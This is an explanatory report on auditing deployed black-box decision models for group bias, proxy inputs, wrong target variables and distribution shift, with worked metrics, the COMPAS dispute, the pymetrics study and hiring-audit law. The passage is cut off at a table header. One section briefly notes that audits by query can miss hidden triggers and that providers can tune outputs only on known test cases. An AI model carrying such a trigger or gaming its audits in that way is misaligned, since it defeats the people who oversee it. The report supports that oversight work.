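# Auditing deployed black-box models for bias, misdirected objectives and failure under changed conditions

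## What an outside auditor can observe

An algorithm audit is an empirical test of how an automated system makes decisions about people. Hospitals, employers, lenders, public agencies and online platforms use such systems to choose whom to treat, interview, lend to or show an advertisement, and the companies that build them mostly keep the workings secret. An auditor without inside access has to work from the system's inputs, its outputs and what happens afterwards to the people concerned. The law now requires some audits. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires an independent bias audit before an employer can use an automated tool for employment decisions, according to Stanford University's course book *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) observed in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that people use the word "audit" for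 almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

### A hiring score seen from outside

Suppose a software company sells an employer a model that scores job applicants from their applications. The employer invites everyone above a cut-off to an interview and rejects the rest. The software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and whoever tests the model is the auditor. The model is a black box to the auditor, who can observe its outputs but not its code, its training data or its parameters (the numerical weights set during training).

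An outside auditor can get evidence about a deployed black-box model from queries and from decision records. With query access, the auditor can submit chosen inputs, here made-up job applications, and see the scores. Because the auditor controls the inputs, if two applications differ only in the applicant's name and repeatedly get different scores, the name is the cause. But made-up applications may look little like the ones the employer really receives. Decision records are logs of real applicants with their scores or decisions and, where available, what happened later, but a difference between groups in these records can have many causes. Vecchione and colleagues make the same distinction between experiments, in which the researcher changes something and measures the effect, and purely observational studies, which are also called algorithm audits.

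The later outcome is the label, the true answer that the model's score estimates. Here, the label is whether an applicant is qualified. An employer normally never learns how a rejected applicant would have done, so suppose that for one season the employer interviewed everyone, whatever their score, and an interview panel recorded who was qualified. Few employers would do this, but it provides the labels needed for the arithmetic.

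A protected attribute is a trait that the law, or the standard the auditor applies, restricts as a basis for treating people differently. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, US law generally prohibits discrimination by race, ethnicity, sex, religion, national origin or age in employment, housing, lending and education. The provider may well have left all of these attributes out of the model's inputs, but other inputs can be proxies, which carry information about a protected attribute. A first name often indicates sex. A postcode, a college and a gap in employment may each be weak evidence of a protected attribute but strong evidence when combined.

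### The measures, from one table of counts

Suppose the season's 800 applicants fall into two groups of equal size, with these results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and invited (true positives) | 160 | 80 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives) | 40 | 20 |
| Unqualified but invited (false positives) | 40 | 60 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 160 | 240 |
| **All applicants** | 400 | 400 |
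| Base rate: qualified ÷ all | 50% | 25% |
| Selection rate: invited ÷ all | 50% | 35% |
| True-positive rate: qualified and invited ÷ qualified | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate: unqualified but invited ÷ unqualified | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value: qualified and invited ÷ invited | 80% | 57% |

The upper part of the table is a confusion table, which sorts cases by decision and true outcome. The figures below it are calculated from those counts. An auditor who looks only at selection rates would compute the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group: 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. An auditor who compares error rates would find no gap, because in both groups a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of an invitation and an unqualified one has a 20% chance. Interviewers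 would see a different gap, since four in five of the invited applicants from group A are qualified, compared with only four in seven from group B.

The base rate links these figures. Write *b* for it, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. Then

selection rate = TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)

positive predictive value = TPR × *b* ÷ selection rate

The columns differ only because *b* changes from 50% to 25%, while TPR and FPR stay fixed at 80% and 20%. An imperfect model cannot in general equalise all of these measures when base rates differ, so somebody has to choose which ones to equalise.

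Calibration concerns the scores rather than the decisions. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the applicants given a 70% chance of being qualified turn out to be qualified, and likewise for every other score. It is calibrated by group if this also holds within each group. Suppose the hiring model gives only two scores, 71% to everyone above the cut-off and 13% to everyone below it. Both scores are accurate for the 800 applicants as a whole, since 240 of the 340 invited applicants are qualified, as are 60 of the 460 rejected ones, but they are not accurate within either group. Of the applicants scored at 71%, 80% are qualified in group A and 57% in group B. For those scored at 13%, the figures are 20% and 8%. Both scores are therefore too low for group A and too high for group B, which no check on the pooled applicants would reveal.

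Removing a protected attribute from a model's inputs does not guarantee equal results, and can cause unequal ones. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimated diabetes risk from a US health survey of about 18,000 people, with and without race and ethnicity among the inputs, and treated screening as worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. Asian patients to whom the race-blind model assigned a risk of 1.15%, below the threshold, had diabetes at a rate close to 2%. The model overestimated the risk for White patients. The paper estimates that the race-blind model would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it.

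### When the applicants or the job change

All these figures describe one season at one employer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design assumption that a model learns patterns from a sample of a population and its users apply them to people from the same population. Deployers break this assumption whenever they open a new office or keep the model for a few years. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use, and it can cause a model that did very well on its training data to fail badly.

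The standard way to sort such differences starts from probabilities. Let *x* stand for the inputs and *y* for the outcome. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models that predict students' answers, sets out the two ways of splitting their joint probability:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y* | *x*) P(*x*) = P(*x* | *y*) P(*y*)

Each kind of shift is a change in one factor.

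- **Covariate shift** is a change in P(*x*), the mix of inputs, while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. The employer starts to advertise at universities and receives far more applications from recent graduates, but a given application is as good a sign of ability as before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.
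- **Outcome shift** is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the relation between inputs and outcome. The employer replaces its accounting software, and experience with the old package no longer makes anyone qualified. The literature mostly calls this concept shift or concept drift. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) the illustration is a language model trained before 2023 that still places the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain after the move to Inter Miami.
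- **Base-rate shift** is a change in P(*y*), how common the outcome is; in the pure case, P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. A competitor closes, and the share of qualified people among the applicants doubles. Other names are label shift and prior probability shift.

The table of counts also shows the effect of a base-rate shift. If group A's base rate fell from 50% to 25% and qualified and unqualified applicants each kept their usual profiles, group A's percentages would become those of group B. The error rates would stay the same, but the positive predictive value would drop from 80% to 57% with no change to the software. Outcome shift can change the error rates too, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls it perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because it changes P(*y* | *x*), which is what a predictive model estimates.

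An outside auditor can detect a change in the mix of inputs from the applications alone, but generally needs fresh labels to detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Real cases usually involve both. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), on models that forecast the course of a disease, traces covariate shift to how each hospital selects its patients, and outcome shift to differing standards of care or to causes missing from the data, such as genetic alterations. Two hospitals can easily differ in all of these ways at once.

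### Four failures in one hiring model

An audit looks for unequal treatment of groups, reliance on proxies, a wrong target variable, and failure under changed conditions. A hiring model can have one of these faults without having another.

Unequal treatment is a difference between groups in decisions or errors. The model in the table fails on selection rates and passes on error rates. A gap in selection rates is a reason to look further, but it doesn't by itself prove that a group was wronged. In the diabetes data of Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients were above the screening threshold, and the gap reflected a real difference in risk.

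Suppose the provider revises the model, and men and women now receive invitations at the same rate. The auditor then submits matched pairs, two applications identical except for a signal of one protected attribute. One application lists a chess club and the other a women's chess club, and the second scores five points lower every time. If the women who apply to this employer have more experience on average, the points they gain for experience can offset the points they lose through the proxy. The decision records then look balanced, even though each woman who lists the women's chess club loses points for it.

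A wrong target is harder to spot, because the labels the auditor uses to check the model may measure the wrong thing too. The target variable is the recorded quantity that the provider trained the model to predict. The ideal target is what the decision is supposed to serve. Suppose the provider of a hiring model had no data on job performance and used past recruiters' choices instead. The model could reproduce those choices almost perfectly, with equal error rates for every group, and still predict job performance poorly. *Against Predictive Optimization* cites a 2019 study in which Obermeyer and colleagues found that a commercial model meant to identify patients' health needs predicted their health costs instead. Less is spent on people with poor access to care than their illness would warrant, so costs understate their needs.

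A model with a good target, no harmful proxies and equal error rates can still fail when the employer uses it in another country, where applicants describe their schooling and careers differently. The audit at head office was correct, but its results no longer apply to the people the model is judging.

The interview is also only one step in hiring. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis by Quillian and colleagues of more than 100 field experiments on racial discrimination in employment. Only 13 of the experiments followed applicants as far as a job offer, and the analysis found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview. An audit that finds no bias in the hiring score therefore doesn't rule out bias in the interview panel.

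### From housing tests to software audits

Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, traces the audit method to activists and private organisations in the 1940s and 1950s, who tested for discrimination in person with some help from academics. The first large published study took place in England in the late 1960s. Its researchers doubted that interviews would give an accurate picture, so they sent white English, white immigrant and black testers to ask for the same housing, jobs and services. In 1969 two British researchers tested by post instead, sending 256 applications for 128 white-collar jobs. This avoided a weakness of testing in person, where any two testers differ in more than the trait under study. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development then showed that audits could work on a national scale. Its 1977 survey ran 3,264 tests in 40 metropolitan areas and found discrimination against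 Black people seeking to rent or buy homes.

Auditors of black-box models face the same problem that these tests addressed. Once discrimination became illegal, few people would admit to it, and statistics on outcomes could not rule out every other explanation. Testers sent in equivalent applicants so that they could observe the decision without the decision-maker's cooperation.

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) applied the idea to Google's advertising system. Sweeney took 63 first names, most of which earlier research had linked to Black or white babies, collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names, and searched for each on google.com and the Reuters news site. Many searches brought up advertisements for Instant Checkmate, a seller of public records, and some of these suggested that the person had an arrest record. On the Reuters site, the word "arrest"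 appeared in 291 of the company's 488 advertisements for Black-identifying names (60%) and 308 of its 638 for white-identifying names (48%). A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Sweeney also calculated an impact ratio of 77%, just under the four-fifths line, by counting an advertisement without the word as the favourable outcome.

The pattern is well established, but its cause is unknown. The advertisements appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record under the name searched, and the company maintained that it had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, without regard to first names. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) sets out two possible causes, deliberate targeting or a system that responded to what users searched for and clicked on, but an outside auditor cannot tell from searches alone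 which is correct.

A year later, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) turned such work into a general programme in *Auditing Algorithms*. They noted one large difference from the housing tests. Those tests had estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of them individually important, while an audit of a search engine singles out one powerful company that is likely to resist.

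Sandvig and colleagues described five audit designs. In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm itself. There is a precedent for requiring disclosure. After American Airlines used its reservation system to list its own flights first, US regulators in 1984 required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria on request. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, because harmful behaviour may arise only when the code meets particular data. Expert programmers had also disagreed in public about what a published part of the ranking code of Reddit, a discussion site, did. In a noninvasive user audit, researchers instead collect what ordinary users see, which yields something close to decision records. In a scraping audit, they send a platform large numbers of automated requests. Neither design, as Sandvig and colleagues describe it, assigns traits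 at random, so causes stay uncertain. A sock-puppet audit does assign them at random, using programs that pose as different kinds of users, but it feeds false data to the platform and carried serious legal risk in the United States. Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced audit was the most promising, because paid or volunteer testers do what the programs would have done and rules against automated access are unlikely to apply to them.

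## Choosing the question, the standard and the kind of access

An audit usually starts with a worry, for example that an employer's screening software is unfair to women. This is too vague to test, because it leaves open which decision, which women and how large a difference would matter. Data could disprove a more specific claim, such as that among people who applied for warehouse jobs at this employer between January and June, women's selection rate at the first screening was at least 0.8 times men's.

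### From a worry to a testable claim

The claim has to name a decision, because a model's score may be used for several. A hiring score might determine both who gets an interview and the order in which recruiters read applications, and a gap can appear in only one of these. The claim also has to name a population. Results for last spring's applicants leave out everyone who didn't apply, including those who never saw the job advertisement.

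The choice of unit (a job, a hospital, a region) can reverse the result. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for warehouse jobs and another 100 from each apply for finance jobs. The model selects 60 from group A and 40 from group B for the warehouse, and 40 from group A and 60 from group B for finance. When the jobs are pooled, each group has 100 selected out of 200, so the impact ratio is 1.0, but within each kind of job it is 0.67.

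Stanford researchers found roughly this pattern in real hiring data, according to *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, an article in the human-resources magazine HRD. They studied 4 million applications to 1,700 positions, all screened by one provider's tool. Averages over all positions hid the problem, but 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the tool failed the four-fifths rule against their group. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, noted that earlier research had averaged across every position a provider screens for. US employment law treats each position separately, so the position is normally the right unit for a hiring audit.

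The tolerance is the largest difference the auditor will accept, and it needs a rule for doubtful cases. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which one claim stands until the evidence against it is strong enough. The paper compares that claim to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. In a small audit, the choice of presumption may settle the result. Suppose a tool selects 15 of 50 women and 20 of 50 men. The impact ratio is 0.75, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 1.29. These data can't overturn a presumption in either direction, so the tool passes if the auditor presumes that it meets the 0.8 standard and does not pass if the auditor presumes that it falls short.

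All of this should be in writing before the auditor sees any data. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. Someone who picks the group, the job and the measure after seeing the data can nearly always find a comparison that shows a gap, or one that doesn't if they want a clean report.

### Why the measure must be chosen

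In the hiring table, the two groups had equal error rates, but an invitation was better evidence of being qualified in group A than in group B. A provider might try to fix this by equalizing the positive predictive value (PPV) instead, but the false-positive rates then have to differ.

The reason is arithmetic. Take *n* people with base rate *p*. The true positives number TPR × *p* × *n*. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − *p*) × *n* people who are truly negative gives

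FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.7 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome positive | 500 | 300 |
| True positives (70% of these) | 350 | 210 |
| All flagged by the model (true positives ÷ 0.7) | 500 | 300 |
| False positives | 150 | 90 |
| True outcome negative | 500 | 700 |
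| **False-positive rate** | **30%** | **12.9%** |

Retraining the model cannot remove this gap while PPV and TPR stay at 0.7 in both groups. The provider could lower the first group's false-positive rate to 12.9% and keep its PPV at 0.7, but that group's true-positive rate would then fall from 70% to 30%, so the model would miss most of the people in the group it is meant to find. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model produces no false positives.

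The auditor has to decide whose question to answer. An applicant who would repay a loan cares about the chance of being refused anyway, which is an error rate. A loan officer looking at a high score wants to know how often such scores are right, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). False positives do the most direct harm when a positive prediction brings a penalty, and false negatives do when it brings help, such as a place in a care programme.

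### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a program by the US company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Judges in several states consulted such scores. In *Machine Bias* (2016), reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of them were charged with a new crime within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. They audited the program from decision records, without Northpointe's code.

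| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: new charge within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have a low score. Northpointe's researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) that a given score meant about the same for both groups, as the last row suggests. They argued that the error rates ProPublica reported reflected the difference in base rates.

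Both sets of figures were correct. Chouldechova published the identity above in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) and applied it to COMPAS. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Except in special cases, scores cannot be calibrated within each group and also have the same average across groups for people with the same outcome.

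The identity also shows roughly how much of the gap comes from base rates. If Black defendants had the base rate of white defendants but kept their own PPV and true-positive rate, their false-positive rate would drop from 45% to about 27%, close to the 23% for white defendants. Base rates therefore account for most of the gap. The gap is still harmful, since a Black defendant who would not have reoffended was nearly twice as likely to get a bad score as a white one. The base rates also count charges, which depend on whom the police arrest as well as on who commits crimes.

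A mistake in defining the population affected one side's measure more than the other's. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off correctly to people who did not reoffend but had kept too many who did. This inflated the base rates and predictive values but did not affect the false-positive and false-negative rates.

### What each kind of access can show

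After fixing the claim, the auditor needs access that could test it. The main kinds differ in what they leave out.

| Access | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | How the output changes when the auditor changes one input | Who really applies, how people use the score, what happens to them later |
| Decision records | Gaps in selection among real people, and gaps in errors where labels exist | The cause of a gap; usually, how rejected people would have done |
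| Scraping or test accounts | What a platform returns to a chosen search or an invented user | What people with years of real history on the platform see |
| Data donated by users | What real users received | How common it is among all users, because donors are volunteers |
| Cooperation with the provider | The training data, the target variable, earlier internal tests | How the model performs for a particular deployer, unless that deployer also shares records |

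It is easy to conclude too much from donated data. For a 2021 Mozilla Foundation study of YouTube, volunteers used a browser extension to report videos they regretted watching, and 71% of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. This is good evidence that the system recommends videos people regret, but it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user is recommended one, because the volunteers chose to take part and decided what to report.

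Each of the four failures requires different evidence. Decision records are enough to detect unequal selection rates. Queries are better for detecting reliance on a proxy, because the auditor can change the suspected input alone. To detect a wrong target, the auditor needs an outcome that the provider did not use, or documents that name the target variable. To test whether a model works at a new hospital, the auditor needs recent records from that hospital, which queries cannot replace.

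The law can also compel providers to grant access. Cen and Alur note that the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, gives researchers special access to data and systems. In other cases the auditor depends on the provider's goodwill, and the provider sets the terms.

### Whether query access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss too much. It contrasts this with white-box access, which lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal calculations and retrain the model, and with what it calls outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation, deployment details and the provider's own test results.

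They argue in part that a model has too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors instead choose inputs that seem relevant, but these have proved unreliable for finding rare failures, such as a hidden trigger that changes the output. Queries also test the whole system at once, so an auditor can't tell whether a good answer came from the model or from a filter placed after it. The results depend on how the auditor wrote the inputs. A model can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased, and a provider that knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases alone.

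Cen and Alur instead recommend query access as the minimum for any auditor, and argue that it has some advantages over inspecting the code and data. Queries show the auditor how the system actually behaves, whereas a skewed training set or a suspicious line of code is only a reason to expect a certain behaviour. The same test works on any model, including a later version built differently. Testing costs less than inspection, so auditors can repeat it often, and it can cover situations that have not yet arisen. The provider can also keep its trade secrets. Cen and Alur admit that auditors cannot learn from queries what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that the results may not give an injured person what a legal claim requires.

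Despite their titles, both papers say that query access alone is sometimes insufficient. They differ on how often an auditor needs more. Casper and colleagues draw their examples largely from general-purpose generative models, where a single rare failure can matter a great deal and a sample of queries can easily miss it. Queries are much better suited to testing a claim about an average, such as that listing a women's club on an application lowers a hiring score by no more than one point on average, provided that the sample resembles real applications. Casper and colleagues are right, however, that queries alone are insufficient to show that a model never does something. To find out whether a model was trained on the wrong target, what they call outside-the-box access is more useful than the weights, because one page of documentation may state that the provider trained the model to predict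 costs.

Once an auditor has fixed the claim and the acceptable risk of a wrong verdict, Cen and Alur's hypothesis test can show whether the available access is enough to support a verdict. If it isn't, the auditor should ask for more access or make a narrower claim.

### What the law requires in December 2026

New York City's Local Law 144 fixes much of an audit's scope in advance. The employer must renew the independent audit every year and publish a summary. Under the city's rules, auditors measure bias with the impact ratio, calculated by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The rules set no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit. Auditors may also pool records from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide the differences between positions that the Stanford researchers found.

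The larger gap is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, weighs the score more than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers for the public notices, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders can't tell which of the remaining employers broke the law, which decided it didn't cover their tools, and which used no such tool. Enforcement hasn't closed the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on 32 companies that the city had already reviewed. The city had found one case of non-compliance, and the Comptroller's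 auditors found at least 17 possible ones.

The European Union's AI Act will require more. High-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, will have to pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. The provider or an outside body will check safety, data quality, transparency and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, 2 August 2028.

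In the United States, the argument is about whether a gap in outcomes should count as discrimination at all. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately shuts out one group, even without proof of intent, unless the job justifies the practice. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 to end this kind of liability as far as possible. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, are unconstitutional. These include the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that, under the opinion, workers would have to trace the gap to one particular policy and show that the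 employer had another option that would work just as well.

Other agencies have moved the same way. The government's personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from federal hiring rules, effective 31 July (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). In August the Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027 (National Law Review). Other agencies could continue to apply them.

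The statute remains in force. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, warns that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. In September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general replied in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed, and that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that because the law forbids only unjustified disparities, it also pushes employers to check that a tool measures what the job needs. An impact ratio is still useful evidence for a private plaintiff or a state, though federal agencies are much less likely to act on it.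 It will be stronger evidence if the auditor ties the gap to one identifiable tool and tests an alternative.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of these rules for hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after being rejected for more than 100 positions at companies that used its products. The court has let him argue that Workday acted as the employers' "agent", because they may have given it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*). In May 2025 it provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective age discrimination claim. On 22 June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must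 Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). These rulings do not establish that the software discriminates, which Workday denies. The company says its tools look only at qualifications.

The most instructive ruling for auditors so far concerns access. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes an order of 29 May 2026 that let Workday withhold its own bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice. Workday also did not have to hand over applicants' data, which belong to its customers, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. It had to produce workforce records from its own hiring, for which it uses the same tools. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes that employers may still have to produce the applicant data under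 subpoena. The plaintiffs may therefore have to collect decision records one employer at a time, even with a court's help.

On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that the case lumps together three features that two companies built on different training data and that each customer switches on and configures for itself. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the collective. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that a hearing on the class action is due in March 2027.

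## Comparing outcomes between groups in decision records

An auditor with a set of decision records can compare how often a screening tool selects people from different groups. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding which records to count and which to combine takes more judgement.

### From raw records to an impact ratio

The auditor first removes records that are not real decisions about real people. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) used records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. They removed test models that had never evaluated a real applicant, applications without a score, and near-identical duplicates. They also corrected a coding error that gave several employers the same ID number. These steps changed the data very little, but an auditor can't know that beforehand. Duplicates are particularly harmful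 to statistical tests because one person who appears three times is counted as three separate decisions.

The auditor next defines which decision counts as favourable. A pymetrics model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and Bommasani and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a recommendation. Some employers divide the scores into three or five tiers instead. If an employer interviews only the top tier, the auditor should use that tier's cut-off, since the impact ratio may be different there.

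The auditor then calculates selection rates and impact ratios within each unit, normally a position. A low ratio could still be due to chance. The usual check is the pooled two-proportion z-test:

p̂ = (*s*₁*n*₁ + *s*₂*n*₂) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *n*₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants in the most selected group, and *s*₂ and *n*₂ are the same figures for the group under test. The pooled rate p̂ is the selection rate of the two groups together. The denominator of *z* estimates how large a gap chance alone would typically produce if both groups really had that rate. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. Then p̂ is 0.5 and

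*z* = 0.20 ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02) = 2.83

If there were no real difference between the groups, *z* would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time. Following US guidance, Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and *z* was at least 1.96. Both conditions are needed because *z* depends on the number of applicants as well as the size of the difference. A tool that selects 5,000 of 10,000 people from one group and 4,800 of 10,000 from another has a *z* of 2.83, but its impact ratio is 0.96. A tool that selects 15 of 50 women and 20 of 50 men has a ratio of 0.75, but its *z* is only 1.05, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

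The z-test is an approximation that becomes unreliable when numbers are very small. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, again following US guidance. For small groups an auditor can use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly.

Comparing each group with the one with the highest selection rate also tends to overstate the gaps, because that group's rate is partly luck, especially if the group is small. An auditor who is free to choose the comparison group can avoid this by naming it in advance.

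### Testing hundreds of positions

A large provider may screen for hundreds of positions. If a tool produced no real differences between groups, about 39 of 772 tests would still pass the 1.96 threshold by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of these false alarms among the positions the auditor flags.

1. Convert each *z* into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference.
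2. Rank the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the p-value at rank *k* with the limit 0.05 × *k* ÷ *m*.
4. Find the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit, and flag that position and all those ranked before it.

Take five positions with p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the auditor flags three positions. Without the correction, the auditor would have flagged four. On average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions should be false alarms.

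Correcting for multiple tests suits an auditor who searches through all the positions a provider screens for. Someone who challenges a single position, chosen in advance, makes only one test and doesn't need the correction. Bommasani and colleagues report results with and without it, noting that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, since regulators can choose which employers to investigate.

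Auditors should report how many people were affected for each flagged position. One useful count is the shortfall, which is how many more people the tool would have selected from a group if it had selected them at the same rate as the most selected group. In the example where the tool selected 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 applicants from the most selected group, the shortfall is 20 Black applicants.

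### How pooling hides a gap

Now suppose that example is Job A, and that the same provider also screens for Job B.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants | *z* for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.83 |
| Job B | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

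If an auditor pools the two jobs, the ratio is 0.91 and the gap could easily be due to chance, so the provider passes even though Job A fails both tests. The higher rate at Job B doesn't help the Black applicants whom the tool turned down for Job A, and if the jobs are at different employers, Job A's employer can't use the other employer's hiring as a defence.

When there are many positions, a large number can fall below the 0.8 threshold even if the average impact ratio is well above it. For example, if the ratios averaged 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.10 and followed a bell curve, about one position in ten would be below 0.8.

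Pooling jobs can also create a gap that exists in no single job. Suppose 20% of applicants are selected for one job and 60% for another, with no difference between groups in either. If 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the first job and 20 for the second, and the numbers are reversed for 100 White applicants, the pooled selection rates are 28% for Black applicants and 52% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.54.

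### The pymetrics records

In the Stanford study behind the advice to audit each position separately, Bommasani and colleagues ran this analysis on the largest set of real hiring decisions that outside researchers have examined. Pymetrics gave them records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto the findings.

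Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who play like the employees. On average, these models recommended 58% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues did not see the employers' final decisions, but they treat the other 42% as rejections because the average position drew about 2,400 applications and recruiters could not have read them all.

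| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | Positions with adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
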